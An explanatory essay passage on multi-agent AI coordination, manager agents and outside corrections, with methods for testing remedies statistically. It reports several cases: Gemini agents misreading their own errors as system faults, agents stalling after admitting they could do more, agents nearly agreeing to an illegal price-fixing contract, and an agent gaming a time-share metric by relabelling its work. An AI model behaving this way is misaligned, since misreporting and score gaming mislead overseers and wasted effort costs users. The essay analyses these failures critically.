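Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the C compiler mentioned earlier, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they had no manager. Each agent chose what to do next, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by saving a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. After finishing, an agent merged its code with everyone else's and deleted its task file.

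This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to compiling a different small existing program. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single enormous job. They all met the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one would have.

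Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the agents could switch more files back to GCC until they found the faulty ones. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Claiming tasks had prevented duplicate work only when the work came in separate pieces, and a person had to find a way to divide the kernel.

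Claude would also spend hours running the full set of tests instead of making progress, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered more of the tests.

Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. These largely determined what the agents worked on, because the agents used failing tests to decide what to fix next. Nobody can tell how much dividing the work among agents contributed without a comparison run in which one agent has the same tests and the same $20,000 budget.

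### Adding a manager

Another option is to put one agent in charge of another. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because it gave discounts and free items to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it.

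Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic doesn't give the dollar amounts, so it isn't clear whether the shop became less generous overall.

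The two agents also wasted time together, sometimes chatting all night about "eternal transcendence", much as Ratliff's agents had carried on planning their trip. Stricter instructions eventually stopped this. Seymour also failed to catch some of Claudius's mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until a staff member told them that US law bans such contracts.

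The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the manager. Claudius had moved to newer models and gained customer-tracking software, a web browser, and stock records showing what it had paid for each item. Customers had also grown tired of pressing it for deals. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second new agent, which handled only custom merchandise, seemed more useful than the manager, perhaps because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

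A manager that runs on the same model as its worker is likely to share its weaknesses. A different model might do better, but Project Vend can't show this because Anthropic introduced many changes at once and had no comparison shop without them.

### Correcting an agent from outside

A person can also tell an agent that it is on the wrong track. In December 2025, the AI Village's agents had five days to pursue goals they chose themselves. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro began by documenting supposed faults in their computers. They gave the faults names such as "The Toast Blockade" and collected them in an "Atlas of Friction". On the second day, a staff member told the agents that nearly all such problems came from their own wrong inputs, and that these two models were especially likely to misread the problems.

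Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that its atlas was based on misinterpretations and that continuing it would waste time. Gemini 3 Pro started a guide based on the rule that the computers were stable and the agents clumsy. The message clearly changed what they wrote about, although Gemini 3 Pro was still writing documents about its computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then spent two and a half days trying to receive one file from another agent by chat, email, shared links and download commands. It succeeded on the last day, after Gemini 3 Pro sent the file in 24 chat messages.

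The correction doesn't seem to have lasted. By July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was again collecting "proof" that a hostile intelligence was interfering with its system. The AI Digest account is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may contain errors. There was also no comparison group that didn't get the message, so some agents might have changed course that week anyway.

Other corrections in the Village had mixed results. When staff questioned GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, both admitted that they could do more but kept waiting. Claude Opus 4.6 acted within minutes when it found out who could publish a website. New information may help more than a question or a reminder because it removes a false belief behind the agent's plan, but this is only a guess from a few episodes. An outside correction also needs someone who has watched long enough to know what is wrong, and the staff member in December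 drew on many hours of observation.

The last resort is to train the model itself, which usually only its developer can do. Lin and colleagues report that training made models more likely to stop early and alert the user when a task was unlikely to succeed. In AllocBench, however, a small model that learned patience on problems with coloured balls did not show it on numerical problems.

### How to test a remedy

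To find out whether a remedy works, an evaluator needs to run the same agent with and without it, several times each, on the same goal and budget. The budget has to include whatever the remedy uses, such as the tokens used by a planner or manager. If the agent without the remedy tends to finish early, it should get more attempts until it has used as much as the agent with the remedy, as in the test of BATS.

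The comparison runs should cover the same period and use the same version of the model. Otherwise, a change such as Project Vend's customers losing interest could look like an effect of the remedy. To test a correction from outside, the evaluator can restart copies of the agent from a state saved just before the correction was sent. Some copies receive the correction, some receive a neutral message of the same length, and the rest receive nothing. The neutral message shows whether the interruption alone was enough to make the agent reconsider. The people who judge the results shouldn't know which runs had the remedy.

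The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5's net income had a standard deviation of $3,541. Detecting a $3,000 improvement would take about $16 \times (3{,}541/3{,}000)^2 \approx 22$ runs with the remedy and 22 without. That many open-world evaluations would be expensive, so remedies are easier to test first in a simulation or from a saved state.

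Human effort belongs in the comparison too. Let $\bar{V}_1$ and $\bar{V}_0$ be the average results with and without the remedy, $H$ the hours people spend preparing it, $N$ the number of runs that will use it, $h$ the hours of help in each run, and $w$ the cost of an hour. The net gain per run is

$$G = (\bar{V}_1 - \bar{V}_0) - w\left(\frac{H}{N} + h\right)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a task list raises the average from $200 to $260 per run. The list takes a person six hours to write and each run takes half an hour to supervise, at $40 an hour. Using the list once loses $200, but using it for 20 runs gains $28 per run. Work on tests like Carlini's may therefore be worthwhile for a long series of projects but wasteful for one. The person's hours also help to show who did the prioritising. If someone has to choose the next task every afternoon, the result may be good even though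 the agent hasn't learned to choose.

### Improvements that aren't real

An agent scored on how it divides its time, for example by being rewarded for more hours on outreach, can raise its score without changing what it does. If it knows it needs 60% outreach, it can keep editing its spreadsheet and call the work "donor research". Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for any task precise enough for a benchmark, and the same applies to targets for shares of time. Costs can also move to another category when nobody is trying to game a score. In Project Vend, refunds and credits rose as discounts fell.

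The share of work an agent spends on each activity is still useful for diagnosis if the agent doesn't know it is being measured and someone else labels the work from the action log. But the evaluator should judge the remedy by the final outcome, such as money raised. If the share spent on outreach doubles and donations stay the same, the agent may have relabelled its work, or too little outreach may not have been the problem.

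A remedy that makes an agent settle on a plan sooner needs a test of the right length. In an invented example, one agent starts writing letters at once and raises $20 an hour. Another spends four hours trying different methods and raises nothing, then finds one that raises $35 an hour. The second agent's total passes the first's after a little over nine hours, so a shorter test would favour the first agent.

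| Hours since the start | Letters from the start | Four hours of exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $35 |
| 10 | $200 | $210 |
| 20 | $400 | $560 |

An evaluator who stopped after five hours would recommend less exploration, even though exploring less would lower the total of a 20-hour run by $160. Liu and colleagues found a similar loss in BATS. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.7% on BrowseComp when the system stopped at the first answer that passed its check, and 24.6% when the system used its remaining allowance to try again. Stopping early saves money, so it could still be the better choice if the savings have another use. To test a remedy meant for 20-hour jobs, the evaluator should run both versions for all 20 hours and record the results along the way. If the real job lasts only five hours, the agent that starts writing letters at once has the better plan.
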